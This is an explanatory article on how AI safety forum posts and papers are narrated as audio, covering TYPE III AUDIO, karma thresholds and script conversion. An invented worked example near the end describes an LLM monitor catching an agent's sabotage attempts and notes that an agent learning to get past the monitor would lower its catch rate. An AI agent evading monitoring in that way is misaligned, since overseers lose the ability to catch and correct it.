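# Audio narration of AI safety forum posts, papers and books

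## What is narrated, who narrates it and how it reaches listeners

An audio narration is a recording of an existing text read aloud by a person or by text-to-speech software. Since about 2021, narrations have covered much of the writing about AI safety on the web. Most are of posts from three discussion forums, but there are also narrations of course readings, research papers, newsletters and books. Text-to-speech software now produces most of the audio. Listeners can play a narration on the web page where the text appeared or in an ordinary podcast app.

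A narrator works from a finished text, whereas an interview podcast creates an original conversation. In *Changes to the 80k podcast*, staff at the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours explain that much of the work behind an episode goes into researching topics, planning the discussion and publicising the result.

Software can also turn a document into a spoken summary, or into a conversation between two synthetic hosts, as Google's NotebookLM does. The listener then hears sentences the author didn't write and can't tell from the audio what the software dropped or added. An AI narration instead reads the author's own words in a synthetic voice, with some cuts and a few spoken notes for listeners who can't see the page.

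The narration of a forum post may leave out much of the article the post is drawn from. In November 2026 the LessWrong user So8res posted excerpts from a much longer Substack article about the AI company Anthropic. The ten-minute narration in LessWrong's feed is of the forum post, so listeners who want the full case, with its video clips, have to go to the article.

### The forums the texts come from

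LessWrong is the oldest of the three. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, started it in 2009 as a community blog about human rationality. His writing also drew people who cared about AI, which is one reason the site has so many AI posts, according to LessWrong's FAQ. The nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure built the current site, and donors fund it.

The same team launched the Alignment Forum in 2018 as a hub for AI safety researchers. It is much smaller. Its *Welcome & FAQ!* reported about two thousand posts by several hundred researchers as the site neared its third birthday. Every post there also appears automatically on LessWrong, which matters for audio.

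The EA Forum serves the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Many of them count AI among the most serious risks. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the site.

All three forums let users vote posts up or down. A vote from a user with a strong record counts for more than a newcomer's, and the weighted total is the post's karma. Staff also curate some posts, selecting them for wider attention. LessWrong's moderators curate three a week on average and email them to a list that had more than 30,000 subscribers in January 2025. Karma and curation together determine which posts become podcast episodes.

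### From a post to a phone

On 17 November 2026 Tom Smith published "A lab employee's guide to raising concerns" on LessWrong, with advice for people at AI companies who are worried about what their employer is doing. It is a convenient example of how a post reaches listeners.

TYPE III AUDIO, which narrates both LessWrong and the EA Forum, supplies client websites with an audio player. According to *Audio embed player*, its guide for website owners, the player looks up a page's address in a database of narrations when the page loads. It loads the narration if there is one and otherwise triggers the creation of a new one, so neither the forum's staff nor the author has to request it.

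Narration starts with a script, an edited version of the written text that goes to the voice. TYPE III AUDIO's *Narration markup* explains that, by default, the system leaves out appendices but tells the listener they exist, and announces a table by its caption or column headings without reading the cells. The script for Smith's post also left out one footnote.

The narration suffers when a service skimps on this step. In September 2024 an older automated podcast, the Nonlinear Library, released a reading of a LessWrong post that consists largely of strange text fragments and their frequency counts. The episode lasts two hours and fifty minutes, presumably because the automated voice read out the list.

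Next, a text-to-speech service turns the script into an ordinary audio file. The file for Smith's post is 15 minutes and 32 seconds long. TYPE III AUDIO was using Microsoft's Azure in 2023. It may well still have been using Azure in February 2026, when an episode description on LessWrong's Apple Podcasts page contained a stray piece of code in the form of Microsoft's label for its Ava voice.

The narration can now be played on the post's own page. To reach podcast apps on phones, it also needs an entry in a podcast feed, an RSS file that lists episodes and gives the web address of each recording. If the post meets the forum's conditions, the system adds it to the feed, and every podcast app that follows the feed finds the new episode the next time it checks. Smith's guide appeared in the feed the day after he published it.

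The entry gives the title and author, the opening paragraphs, a link to the original and an outline with the starting time of each of the post's twelve sections. It also includes the post's images, but Apple Podcasts and Spotify don't display images in episode descriptions. Listeners on those apps missed a Bernie Sanders meme and some tweets by Elon Musk in Smith's post, and more than a dozen charts, diagrams and tables in the same week's episode on slowing AI development by reallocating computing power.

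### Who has made the narrations

People read this sort of writing aloud for years before synthetic voices were good enough to do it. The Slate Star Codex podcast was a volunteer reading of Scott Alexander's blog of the same name, which continues as Astral Codex Ten. The podcast's first narrator went by Jeremiah. Perrin Walker, known online as Solenoid Entity, began editing it in about 2017 and took over as narrator and publisher in 2020. Some authors read their own work. Joe Carlsmith recorded several of his blog posts, and Holden Karnofsky recorded his "Most Important Century" series.

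In July 2021 Garrett Baker and David Reinstein, also volunteers, set up the EA Forum Podcast. They stopped narrating posts after January 2022, and from September 2022 the feed carried weekly summaries of the forum by two other contributors.

Nonlinear, a small organisation concerned with existential risks and extreme suffering, had concluded that human narrators could never keep up. Its Nonlinear Library took each day's most upvoted posts from all three forums, converted them to audio with text-to-speech and released them as a podcast. In the launch post, Nonlinear complained that existing reading apps crashed, lost the listener's place and made listeners stop every few minutes to choose another article. A podcast feed avoided most of these problems because people already had a podcast app that worked.

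The library's launch date is uncertain. In the same post, Nonlinear mentioned an existing EA Forum podcast, most likely Baker and Reinstein's, which would put the launch after July 2021. By late 2022, the EA Forum team described the library as an established project.

The LessWrong Curated Podcast began in 2022 and returned to human narration. Two people suggested the idea to a member of the LessWrong team over dinner. The team member approached Walker, and the podcast launched about a week later with five recordings.

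TYPE III AUDIO started that October, with Peter Hartree as chief executive and Walker as senior narrator. Its founding announcement, *Thanks for tuning in*, promised more than 500 hours of human narration and thousands of hours of AI narration in the first year. *Year 1 review*, which Hartree wrote in the autumn of 2023, reports 119 hours of human narration and roughly 500 of AI narration. The AI service only began operating in June 2023, which partly explains its shortfall.

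Hartree also disclosed that the first year cost about $320,000, nearly all of it pay. A $300,000 grant from the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund covered most of this, and paying clients brought in about $50,000. So the system that now narrates the forums began as a charitable project, although Hartree noted that he personally owns it.

In *Announcement* (30 May 2023), peterhartree, Walker and colleagues told EA Forum users that every new post would have an AI narration for the next few weeks, as a pilot. They suggested thinking of it as a second version of the Nonlinear Library and thanked Kat Woods and the Nonlinear team for their advice. TYPE III AUDIO's *Review of 2023 Q2* (2023) reports that more than 200 posts were narrated in June and that the narrations would continue for the rest of the year.

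TYPE III AUDIO's *Announcement* of 20 July 2023 then opened a similar trial on LessWrong, where Walker still read most curated posts for the time being. In *Announcement*, on 18 August, peterhartree, Walker and colleagues (2023) extended AI narration on the EA Forum to archive posts with more than 100 karma and said that human narration of curated posts there would stop. By the time of Hartree's review, the system was narrating over 500 posts a month for the two forums. Hartree planned to close the human narration service in late 2024, leaving Walker to continue independently.

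That left two automated services narrating many of the same posts. The Nonlinear Library published its last narrations on 22 September 2024, after thousands of episodes. Four days later, the team released a one-minute farewell episode telling subscribers to switch to the forums' official channels, since duplicating them no longer achieved anything.

### What runs in late 2026

The main LessWrong feed, "LessWrong (Curated & Popular)", carried eleven episodes between 16 and 22 November 2026. They ranged from 59 seconds to almost 47 minutes and totalled nearly three and a half hours. Every entry credits TYPE III AUDIO. The feed is not filtered for AI safety, so a post on how sandboxed AI models can pass each other messages appears near one on why street furniture is ugly. A second LessWrong feed has a lower karma threshold, for listeners who want more posts.

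The EA Forum also has a smaller and a larger feed. The larger one, EA Forum Podcast (All audio), had new episodes on 6 October 2026. It is unclear whether the smaller one, Curated & Popular, is still active. Pod Engine, a podcast directory, lists no episodes in it after 6 June, but the directory may not have refreshed its page.

The EA Forum's narrations have continued while the forum's staff shrank. Sarah Cheng, who ran the forum until she handed it to Toby Tremlett in summer 2026, estimated in *Moving on from the EA Forum* (2026) that CEA was spending the equivalent of just over one and a half full-time employees on it that year. Etherington (2026), in *EA Forum Update*, put the engineering share at less than one full-time person, while the team was rebuilding the entire site. A podcast that needed regular work from the forum's staff would have been an obvious thing to cut.

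Both forums are clients of TYPE III AUDIO, so LessWrong's donors and CEA presumably pay for the narration. The service also has other customers, and in late August 2026 its website listed feeds for the AI safety group Redwood Research, the research institute Epoch AI, the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, the AI Safety Fundamentals courses and Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, among others.

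The Alignment Forum does not appear on that list. The Nonlinear Library used to convert the forum's posts to audio directly, with no minimum score. Since the library closed, a technical post from the forum reaches podcast listeners mainly through its automatic copy on LessWrong, where it must get enough votes from a much broader readership or be selected by a moderator.

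## How posts are selected for the audio feeds

Almost any new post on LessWrong or the EA Forum can have a narration on its own page, whatever its score. The podcast feeds are more selective because subscribers receive every episode, including ones they wouldn't have chosen. Readers' votes on the forums largely determine which forum posts are included.

### Karma thresholds

The Nonlinear Library, the first of these feeds, converted EA Forum posts that reached 25 karma and LessWrong posts that reached 30. It included every Alignment Forum post because so few appeared there. In the LessWrong version of the announcement, Nonlinear explained that it set these thresholds based on how often people posted, how relevant the posts were to effective altruism, and how good posts at a given score tended to be.

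Nonlinear also argued that the bar for selection should be low because a few pieces of research matter far more than the rest, and it is hard to tell in advance which ones they will be. A service that narrates nearly everything will probably include them, but it will also produce a large number of episodes, most of which any one listener will skip.

Nonlinear later added playlists of the roughly 400 most upvoted posts on each forum, partly for newcomers. The most upvoted posts don't always suit a playlist. One LessWrong user pointed out that the top four on that site's list included a list of textbooks, which isn't an essay, and Yudkowsky's preface to a book, which is of little use on its own. An EA Forum user suggested adjusting the ranking for vote inflation. Equally good posts collect more votes as a forum grows, so a raw ranking favours recent years. Nonlinear agreed to make the adjustment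 if it produced another list.

When AI narration began on the EA Forum in May 2023, TYPE III AUDIO ran two official feeds. The main one, "Curated & Popular", included curated posts and posts with more than 125 karma. The second, "All audio", included curated posts, posts with more than 30 karma and "other great writing". TYPE III AUDIO published no rule for choosing this other writing.

LessWrong uses the same two thresholds. Its Curated & Popular feed includes all curated posts and all posts with at least 125 karma, and its description directs anyone who wants more to a "30+ karma" feed. Nonlinear used the same lower threshold for typical LessWrong posts. Only Alignment Forum posts now have to meet a threshold that didn't apply to them before.

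### Why there are two feeds

Before the pilot, the EA Forum had a single feed, called "All audio", and most subscribers were on it. Adding every post above 30 karma would have sent them about four episodes a day. TYPE III AUDIO thought most of them wouldn't want that many, although it cited no survey or listening data. So it renamed the existing feed "Curated & Popular" and opened a new "All audio" feed. Existing subscribers stayed on the shorter selection by default, and people who wanted more had to subscribe to the new feed.

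At least one listener's experience supports the decision. This person commented on the announcement that they did not have time even for the AI-related episodes in the larger feed.

LessWrong's larger feed is even busier. In early May 2026, LessWrong released seven episodes there within two days, totaling just under two and a quarter hours. One was the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly AI roundup, which ran 87 minutes, and another was a job advertisement from the French Center for AI Safety.

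A fixed threshold also lets in more posts as a forum gets busier. The Curated & Popular feed had 362 episodes in late 2024, more than two years after it started, and 721 by 16 January 2026, according to LessWrong. Part of the difference is because the feed relied on human readers in its first year, which limited the number of recordings. Even so, people who subscribed in 2023 for a short selection now get many more episodes.

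### Feeds that organisations commission

Writers can also have TYPE III AUDIO narrate their own website, which requires no votes and comes with a podcast feed that updates automatically. The company argues to clients that podcasts announce new work better than newsletters, because an app shows new episodes on their own screen, while an email may end up under "Promotions".

The company's list in late August 2026 suits organisations that publish on a schedule. The ChinAI newsletter and Sentinel, which publishes a weekly roundup of global risks, each had a new episode on all three Mondays from 10 to 24 August. Redwood Research had three episodes between 31 July and 27 August. The list also includes the publication AI Frontiers and finished works such as an online introduction to utilitarianism.

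Some pieces get in both ways. On 26 August, LessWrong's Curated & Popular feed carried an investigation by Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk into how AI agents behaved during a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. The next day the same piece appeared in Redwood's feed, credited only to Greenblatt. The difference between the two routes matters more for work that readers overlook. A Redwood post with 20 karma can still become an episode in Redwood's feed, but an independent researcher's post with the same karma needs a moderator's help to get into either LessWrong feed.

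A prolific author can also have a separate feed. *LessWrong posts by zvi* carries only Mowshowitz's writing and has 433 episodes, more than the Curated & Popular feed had in late 2024.

### A sample of 39 episodes

The rules don't mention subject matter, so the only way to find out how much of the main LessWrong feed is about AI is to count episodes. The sample here combines 11 consecutive episodes that TYPE III AUDIO narrated for the feed between 16 and 22 November 2026 with 28 episodes that LessWrong released between 26 September 2025 and 5 February 2026. The 28 are not consecutive, so the sample is a poor guide to trends. An episode counts as being about AI if its title, opening and outline are mainly about AI systems, their risks, or the companies and policies involved.

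| Release dates | Episodes | Mainly about AI | Total length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 September to 22 October 2025 | 23 | 10 | 6 h 28 min |
| 24 January to 5 February 2026 | 5 | 4 | 2 h 33 min |
| 16 to 22 November 2026 | 11 | 7 | 3 h 26 min |
| All | 39 | 21 | 12 h 27 min |

AI is the subject of 54% of the episodes. Including four debatable ones would raise the share to 64%. They are a biotech founder's plea to AI developers for more time, a post about Twitter rumours that Anthropic had leaked a story about Nvidia's chief executive, a short story set in a future full of AI, and a long essay on ethics with a section on AI development.

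The AI episodes are longer, with a median of about 19 minutes compared with 9 for the rest, so they take up two thirds of the listening time. Someone who subscribes for AI safety will still hear posts on measles in Canada, the dangers of meditation, a stay in hospital and an Ursula Le Guin story.

The median episode in the sample lasts 15 and a half minutes. Fourteen episodes are shorter than ten minutes and six are longer than half an hour. The shortest, the biotech founder's plea, lasts 59 seconds. The longest, Zach Furman's "Deep learning as program synthesis", lasts nearly 72 minutes. It contains 73 pieces of mathematical notation, so technical writing can evidently pass the threshold even when it is hard to follow by ear.

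### Whose posts get through

Most posts selected for narration are recent. Of the 38 sampled episodes with a known publication date for the post, 27 came out within two days of the post, another five within four days, and the remaining six after 8 to 24 days. The moderators may have chosen some of those six posts late, or the posts may have gathered votes slowly.

Early upvotes also lead to later votes. *Improving on the Karma System* explains that LessWrong, which inherited karma from Reddit's software, shows high-scoring posts to more people, who can then vote for them. A post that does badly in its first hours is seen by fewer readers who could raise its score, and it may miss the audio feed for that reason alone.

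Votes also differ in weight. In *revisiting the karma system*, an EA Forum user who had written fewer than a dozen top-level posts reported that their strong vote was worth 5 karma and would soon be worth 6. The user thought this was far too much compared with a beginner's vote, but pointed out that the people with the most karma tend to be the most active members and probably the most committed. Six strong votes worth 5 karma each would add 30 karma, enough on their own to get a post into the larger feed. A post would need 25 such votes to get into the smaller feed, so a handful of friends can't easily put one there.

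DirectedEvolution (2026), in *Rats just wanna have fun*, used the AI coding tool Claude Code to look for patterns in LessWrong's archive. Topic and surface features of the language explained only a little of the variation in karma, and the author's identity explained quite a bit more. Readers may vote for names they recognise, or some people may be better writers, but these explanations can't be distinguished from this analysis. About half of a post's reception remained unexplained.

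The sample only modestly supports the idea that a few favourite authors fill the feed. Five people wrote or co-wrote 11 of the 39 episodes. The user Algon had three within eight days, all short pieces of personal advice or warning, while jenn, Tomás B., Anna Salamon and Ryan Greenblatt had two each. The other 28 episodes came from authors who appear once. Mowshowitz doesn't appear, although one of his posts was in the same feed in August 2026. A regular newsletter has a big advantage in the 30-karma and commissioned feeds, but apparently a much smaller one in the 125-karma feed.

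DirectedEvolution also found that LessWrong readers love fun posts, and that authors who break a long run of low scores usually do it with a personal, funny or practical post. Posts about AI, existential risk and health have also earned more karma in recent years, and the mix of posts in the sample is close to this overall pattern.

Posts with broad appeal can crowd out specialised work. All ten of the EA Forum's highest-scoring posts from 2022 were about the effective altruism community itself, although such posts received less than a third of all karma. Most members have an opinion about the community, but a technical post may be very useful to fifty people and mean nothing to everyone else. Even with enthusiastic support from those fifty, it might not reach 125 karma.

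Moderators can correct for this by curating a post that few people voted for, but they curate only about three a week. The LessWrong feed carried eleven episodes in the week to 22 November 2026, so most of those must have qualified through karma.

Ben Pace, a member of the LessWrong team, published some data on how karma relates to curation in "Contra Pace on the Decline of Great Writing on LessWrong" (21 November 2026). The post is a mock rebuttal of his own earlier argument that the site's great writers were better in the past, which he based on a graph of the authors whom moderators had curated and the years they joined. The entry for TYPE III AUDIO's narration reproduces the new charts' captions. According to one, a post in the top 5% is "much less likely to get curated", presumably than a comparable post in earlier years. In another, Pace celebrates the growth in posts, votes and users.

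Growth in the number of posts would be enough to cause the decline. If the number of posts doubles and the moderators still pick three a week, a post in the top 5% has roughly half the chance of being picked that it had before. As the number of posts grows, curation also supplies a shrinking share of the feed and votes supply a growing one.

### What subscribers miss

The feeds include posts but not their comments. One EA Forum user asked Nonlinear to include the top comments too, or any with more than 40 upvotes, because a post that asks a question is of little use without the answers. Kat Woods of Nonlinear replied that she would love to, but that it would be technically very difficult.

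A co-founder of the volunteer EA Forum Podcast made the same request when the forum began its official human narrations, arguing that the comments on many posts are worth more than the post and help listeners judge whether to believe it. A member of the new narration team called it a good idea and wanted to start experimenting immediately, but warned that not every post has comments worth reading aloud. The team member had already suggested recording some replies to one post, then lost track of the plan. In November 2026 the episode outlines still covered only the posts.

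Listeners may now miss less discussion than they once did. DirectedEvolution (2026) reports in *No comment* that LessWrong's top authors comment on each other's posts less than they used to, and hypothesizes that the site has lost engaged readers more than it has lost writers. A listener who wants to join a discussion has to go back to the page. TYPE III AUDIO links to it in each episode description, but Nonlinear's main feed lacked these links for technical reasons. One of Nonlinear's daily listeners had called the link the most crucial missing feature, because it would let them comment quickly or look through the thread while travelling.

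Posts get into the feed based on their karma, but subscribers can't see the scores there. During the 2023 pilot, a listener asked TYPE III AUDIO to put each post's score near the top of the episode description, to make it easier to choose what to listen to. The listener acknowledged that this might encourage herd behaviour and that a score taken after one day wouldn't be very informative. They guessed that scores settle after three to seven days. TYPE III AUDIO replied that the idea seemed reasonable if the company could keep the scores up to date. The same listener asked for authors' names, which the company added at once. The entries from November 2026 include authors' names but not scores.

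Older posts rarely appear, because the feeds deliver posts that have just qualified. Nonlinear's all-time lists were one way to hear older posts. The EA Forum's narrations of its archive are another, but listeners have to find each post's page first.

The last gap is that when a post mainly points to other material, the narration can leave that material out. In January 2026 the LessWrong feed carried "The inaugural Redwood Research podcast", which announces a conversation edited down from four hours of footage. The narration lasts 3 minutes and 27 seconds. It includes notes on editing video with Claude Code but stops just after the transcript heading, so listeners hear none of the conversation. The narration of Sam Marks's post introducing two papers on a training method called inoculation prompting lasts four minutes and doesn't include the papers.

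Authors can prevent this by copying the full text into the forum post. Thomas Larsen and a co-author did so with their proposal for slowing AI development, and the resulting narration runs 39 minutes.

One EA Forum listener asked the narration team to read the linked document instead of the post, citing "AGI and lock-in" as an example. The team agreed that this would be valuable in many cases and said that such feedback made the change more likely. The short episodes above suggest that the system still reads the post, at least on LessWrong.

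## How a web page becomes a script that can be read aloud

Every narration starts from a web page, and much of a web page makes no sense when spoken. A synthetic voice given the bare text will read out link addresses, footnote numbers and table cells without saying what they are. Much of the work in AI narration is therefore turning the page into a script before any speech is generated.

TYPE III AUDIO built the main parts of its system in late 2022. According to the company's *Review of Q4*, the system could extract the text from any web address, apply a set of automatic rewrites and put the resulting script in a Google Doc for someone to review. In *Hello listeners*, the company said it planned to have people edit scripts only where necessary, for example to describe graphs and images.

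The company has described the parts of the conversion in several places, and together they make six steps:

1. Extract the article's text from the page at a given address.
2. Remove what listeners won't want to hear, such as long URLs and academic citations.
3. Rewrite what the voice would get wrong, such as acronyms and slashes.
4. Add audio notes, which are spoken remarks telling the listener that there is a heading, a list or a table at this point.
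5. Send the script to a text-to-speech service, which returns an audio file.
6. Publish the file in the player on the page and, if the post qualifies, in a podcast feed.

The player from TYPE III AUDIO triggers new narrations automatically, so nobody has to approve the script any longer. People still step in when something goes wrong. When an EA Forum user asked about audio for the EA Handbook, a set of introductory readings, someone replied in *EA Handbook Audio Reading* that forum staff had manually turned on audio for all the posts, but some needed more work from TYPE III AUDIO.

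Probably no one checks each episode before it goes out. On 21 November 2026, LessWrong released a 47-minute episode about AI companies retiring old models. Its title was a pair of quotation marks with nothing between them, although the post's web address contains a usable title.

Google gives publishers more control over what its auto-narrated audiobooks read aloud. According to *Edit an auto-narrated audiobook*, the software leaves out footnotes, tables and the text of figures by default, but it shows the publisher the script with these passages struck out. The publisher can restore a single passage or a whole category.

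### What plain text-to-speech gets wrong

TYPE III AUDIO's *AI narration*, an undated page promoting its service, has the most detailed list of errors. It compares TYPE III AUDIO's narrations with those of a competitor, the Nonlinear Library, which was announced on LessWrong on 19 October 2021, according to that site's *Audio* page. TYPE III AUDIO chose the examples, so they don't show how often such errors occurred. Nonlinear had spent time fixing formatting errors and mispronunciations before the launch, and it gave listeners a form for reporting more.

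Still, the errors are specific enough to check. In a post about landmines, the Nonlinear voice read "2/3rds" as "two three R D S" and "IED" (improvised explosive device) as "E D". In a post about biosecurity policy, it ignored the slash in "DURC/ePPP research", which ran two categories of dangerous research together. It also read "ePPP" as "ep", though TYPE III AUDIO conceded that this might be right if people in the field say it that way.

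The company's own system spells out acronyms letter by letter unless its database has a different pronunciation, which it needs for acronyms said as words, such as "NASA". It usually replaces a slash with "or", but it has to recognise fractions first, because "two or thirds" would be no better than Nonlinear's version. The company kept asking listeners to report even minor mistakes because each report can become another rule or database entry.

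The footnotes were a more serious problem. Nonlinear's voice read them straight after the biosecurity article, without indicating that the article was over. A listener would have heard a series of disconnected remarks, with no way to match them to their sentences.

### Headings, lists and footnotes

A heading read in plain speech sounds like a short, odd sentence, so TYPE III AUDIO marks headings with audio notes. In August 2023 it also added chapter markers to the episode descriptions, so that listeners could see a post's outline and skip to a section. On a web page, the player can put a play button beside each heading that exactly matches a chapter title in the audio.

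Lists are harder, because the software has to announce them without annoying the listener. The narration of the company's own launch announcement on LessWrong made two mistakes with lists. One commenter noticed that at 0:44 the voice announced the end of a list when there had been no list, and guessed that a colon had caused the error. At 0:52 the voice introduced a real list too early, before the subheading above it. In reply, peterhartree and colleagues said they used fairly complex logic to avoid repeating notes too often while keeping the helpful ones, and were still experimenting. Another commenter really liked how the narration handled headlines and lists.

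TYPE III AUDIO originally wanted to treat footnotes according to their content. On its page about the biosecurity post, it distinguished footnotes that a listener needed from those that only gave a reference, which the voice should mention but not read. LessWrong's feed now takes a simpler approach. Of the eleven episodes from 16 to 22 November 2026, three have a notice in their descriptions that the narration omits the post's footnotes, ten footnotes in all. Omitting them avoids Nonlinear's confusing ending, but authors often put qualifications in footnotes, and a listener who is driving won't see the notice.

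### Images, tables and code

An image on a web page can have a visible caption and alt text, a hidden description for people who can't see the image. When the EA Forum pilot began, the narrations included captions but not alt text, because TYPE III AUDIO had written the code for alt text but forgotten to release it. By the LessWrong launch in July 2023, the company listed alt text among the things its system narrated.

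The system apparently still does this. In June 2026, an episode outline on LessWrong's Apple Podcasts page had an entry at 4 minutes and 32 seconds that consisted of Microsoft's code for a synthetic voice, followed by the words "Diagram comparing three types of AI assistant response tampering methods". Most likely, the script contained a description of the diagram and an instruction about which voice should read it, and the software treated both as a heading.

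Listeners learn very little from many of the descriptions. The episode descriptions from November 2026 include "Line graph", "Bar graph titled" and "Table comparing". Several break off where a title in quotation marks would probably begin, so the software may be treating the opening quotation mark as the end of the description. Even a complete title doesn't show whether the line rises or falls. In August 2023 the company said the main weakness of AI narration was that some posts really benefit from a human-written summary of their graphs, tables and images. It considered offering "human-edited AI narrations" of curated posts to fix this.

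The early system replaced each table with a note telling the listener to look at the original post. Listeners now hear the caption or column headings, which at least helps them judge whether the table is worth looking up. The current system also announces collapsed boxes, which readers click to open, but does not read their contents.

Computer code gets a placeholder too. Soon after the LessWrong launch, a commenter reported strange narration on a post about the geometry of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The system had treated each block of code separately and repeated the placeholder for each one. TYPE III AUDIO promised a fix for the following week but acknowledged a harder problem, which is that text in code blocks is usually unsuitable for narration, but in this post it should ideally have been read aloud. The formatting alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

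### Formulas

LessWrong writers use LaTeX for mathematics, a typesetting language in which a fraction or an exponent is a short string of commands. Hearing these commands read aloud would be useless to a listener, so the software has to translate them into words or leave them out.

Translating a simple formula into words works well. Paper2Audio's *Making text to speech word highlighting work for complex documents* gives an example from another narration service. A sentence contains the formula x² + y² = r², a citation number and a reference to "Part III". The voice reads the formula as "x squared plus y squared equals r squared", drops the citation and reads "Part III" as "Part 3". The service also highlights words on the page as it reads them, so it has to track which spoken words match which part of the original. It highlights the entire formula as one block.

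When TYPE III AUDIO launched its narrations on LessWrong, it promised to handle LaTeX "gracefully in all cases" and to narrate it in some simple cases. One commenter laughed because the voice had just mispronounced the word "latex".

Narrations of posts with a lot of notation now open with a warning. In February 2026, the narration of Thomas Kwa's post on forecasting AI progress began with a note that the article contained 31 uses of LaTeX notation, so the narration might be difficult to follow. The note, which LessWrong reproduces in the episode description, also directed listeners to the original text. It is unclear how many formulas a post needs before the system adds this note.

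### What authors can change

Website owners can override the defaults by adding labels to their pages' HTML, the code that gives a web page its structure. TYPE III AUDIO offers three of them:

| Label | Effect |
|---|---|
| `t3a-do-not-narrate` | The system removes the passage before narration. |
| `t3a-audio-note` | The voice reads a passage that the page can hide from readers. |
| `t3a-must-narrate` | The voice reads an appendix, table, collapsed box or long example in full. |

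The second label needs a matching rule in the site's stylesheet, or the note meant for listeners will also appear on the page.

The third label makes the voice read a table row by row, giving the column name before each value. This works for tables of up to about 3,000 words of narration, or roughly 20 minutes, including the repeated column names. A table with five columns and 200 rows would reach that limit even if every column name were two words long and every value one word. If a table is too long, the voice gives the usual announcement and reads none of it. If the table is in an appendix, the author has to label the whole appendix, because the system otherwise leaves out the appendix, including the table.

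There is no separate label for formulas, but an author can combine the first two labels, using one to remove the formula from the script and the other to supply a version in words. The same method works for graphs. TYPE III AUDIO gives the example of a note explaining that a chart shows time horizons doubling roughly every seven months, which is far more useful than "line graph".

The company intends the labels for exceptions. An organisation that wants every appendix read aloud can ask for a different default. WordPress users can apply two of the labels through a plugin without editing code, and instructions exist for people who write in Markdown and publish with the website generator Jekyll. There are no instructions for the editors on LessWrong or the EA Forum, so an author there may have to write to the company or put the explanation in the visible text.

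### A worked example

An invented passage about monitoring AI systems shows how these rules combine. On the page, it looks like this:

> **Watching for sabotage**
>
> An LLM monitor checks an agent's work for theft/sabotage. If it catches each attempt with probability q, it catches at least one of n attempts with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.¹ For q = 0.5, this gives:
>
> | Attempts | Chance of catching at least one |
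> |---|---|
> | 1 | 50% |
> | 2 | 75% |
> | 5 | 97% |
>
> ¹ This holds only if the attempts are independent.

The narration script might then look like this. Each element is handled as in TYPE III AUDIO's published rules or the recent LessWrong episodes, but the wording of the notes and the formula is invented.

> Heading: Watching for sabotage.
>
> An L L M monitor checks an agent's work for theft or sabotage. If it catches each attempt with probability q, it catches at least one of n attempts with probability one minus one minus q to the power of n. For q equals 0.5, this gives: There's a table here, with the columns "Attempts" and "Chance of catching at least one". See the original text.

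The acronym and the slash cause no trouble, but the formula is ambiguous without its brackets. A listener could easily take it to mean 1 − (1 − qⁿ), which gives 25% for two attempts, the chance of catching both, instead of 75%, the chance of catching at least one. The listener could have spotted the mistake from the table, but its numbers are missing too.

The script also leaves out the footnote, so listeners don't learn that the formula is valid only for independent attempts. If an AI agent learns from its first attempt how to get past the monitor, its later attempts aren't independent, and the true chance of catching it could be much lower than the formula gives.

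If the table had the third label, the voice would continue, "Attempts: 1. Chance of catching at least one: 50 percent," and so on through the rows. Reading a table this small takes a few seconds and is clearly worth it. The author could also help both listeners and readers by moving the footnote into the main text and adding a few words about the formula, such as "that is, one minus the chance that every attempt succeeds".

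### A post with 329 uses of LaTeX

Real posts can be much harder. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* is a LessWrong post about a 1970 result by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby. The theorem concerns regulators, such as thermostats, that keep an outcome steady while conditions vary. Conant and Ashby claimed that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. The post argues that their mathematics proves only that the best regulator that isn't needlessly complicated always responds the same way to the same state of the system.

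The post is an introduction for readers who know only basic probability, and a moderator curated it for its simplicity. Its narration still opens with a warning about 329 uses of LaTeX. The post has roughly 3,500 words of ordinary prose, or one piece of notation for every ten or eleven words.

The count of 329 formulas makes the post seem harder to narrate than it is. Most of them must be single letters, such as R for the regulator, S for the system and Z for the outcome, which a voice can read easily. A lone S counts the same as the full equation for entropy, the measure of uncertainty on which the proof depends. A better warning would count only the formulas that the voice couldn't read.

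The post would not make sense if the script left out the letters. One plain-text extraction drops all the notation and produces sentences such as "When is a deterministic function of , this is sometimes true". A voice reading that text would not pause at the gaps, so listeners might think they had missed something by not paying attention.

Reading every symbol correctly still wouldn't be enough, because the post introduces its setup with a diagram and uses several tables in its worked example. One table gives the outcome for each combination of system and regulator, and others show how often each regulator picks each response. The reader has to look back at the table of outcomes to see why one regulator does better than another. Under the default rules, a listener hears the example's conclusions but not the numbers behind them.

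### When the text changes

An author can correct a post at any time, but the recording stays as it was. The LessWrong launch announcement had this problem, as listeners heard that Walker would continue to narrate "selected" curated posts while the text had "most". The commenter who spotted the difference presumed that someone had edited the text after the system generated the audio. They worried about a much worse case, in which an author adds a note disowning an entire essay and people keep listening to the original argument. They thought the audio should at least indicate that it was out of date.

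TYPE III AUDIO replied in July 2023 that the problem was relatively easy to fix. At the time, it could make a new narration on request, and it was planning a feature that would detect significant changes and re-narrate the post automatically.

The difficult part is deciding which edits are significant enough to justify a new recording. A simple count of changed words would treat a corrected typo, which rarely justifies one, the same as an added "not", which can reverse a conclusion.

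It is unclear whether the automatic check was ever used. The company's current guides to its player and its labels don't mention it. The player finds narrations by web address, which normally stays the same when an author edits a post, so an edit alone wouldn't make it request a new one. The system also creates the narration soon after a post goes up, when the first commenters are pointing out mistakes, so the audio may not include the corrections.

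A new recording also may not reach everyone. The player on the page can switch to it immediately, but a podcast subscriber may already have the old file on their phone. Deleting a post raises the same problem. When someone asked in 2021 whether the Nonlinear Library would automatically remove the audio of a deleted post, Kat Woods called it a good idea and added it to the to-do list.

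## Human readers and synthetic voices: cost, speed and listeners' preferences

In 2023, having a person read a script cost at least fifty times as much as using a text-to-speech service, and the recording usually came out later. Both forums switched to text-to-speech, although some listeners disliked the new voice enough to stop listening.

### What an hour of narration costs

Before launching its library in 2021, Nonlinear looked into hiring remote workers to read posts aloud. It estimated that they would cost at least $30 an episode, compared with about $1 for software. It thought human readers might record only seven articles a week, even with a lot of management. It also didn't want the ongoing work of managing readers and replacing those who left.

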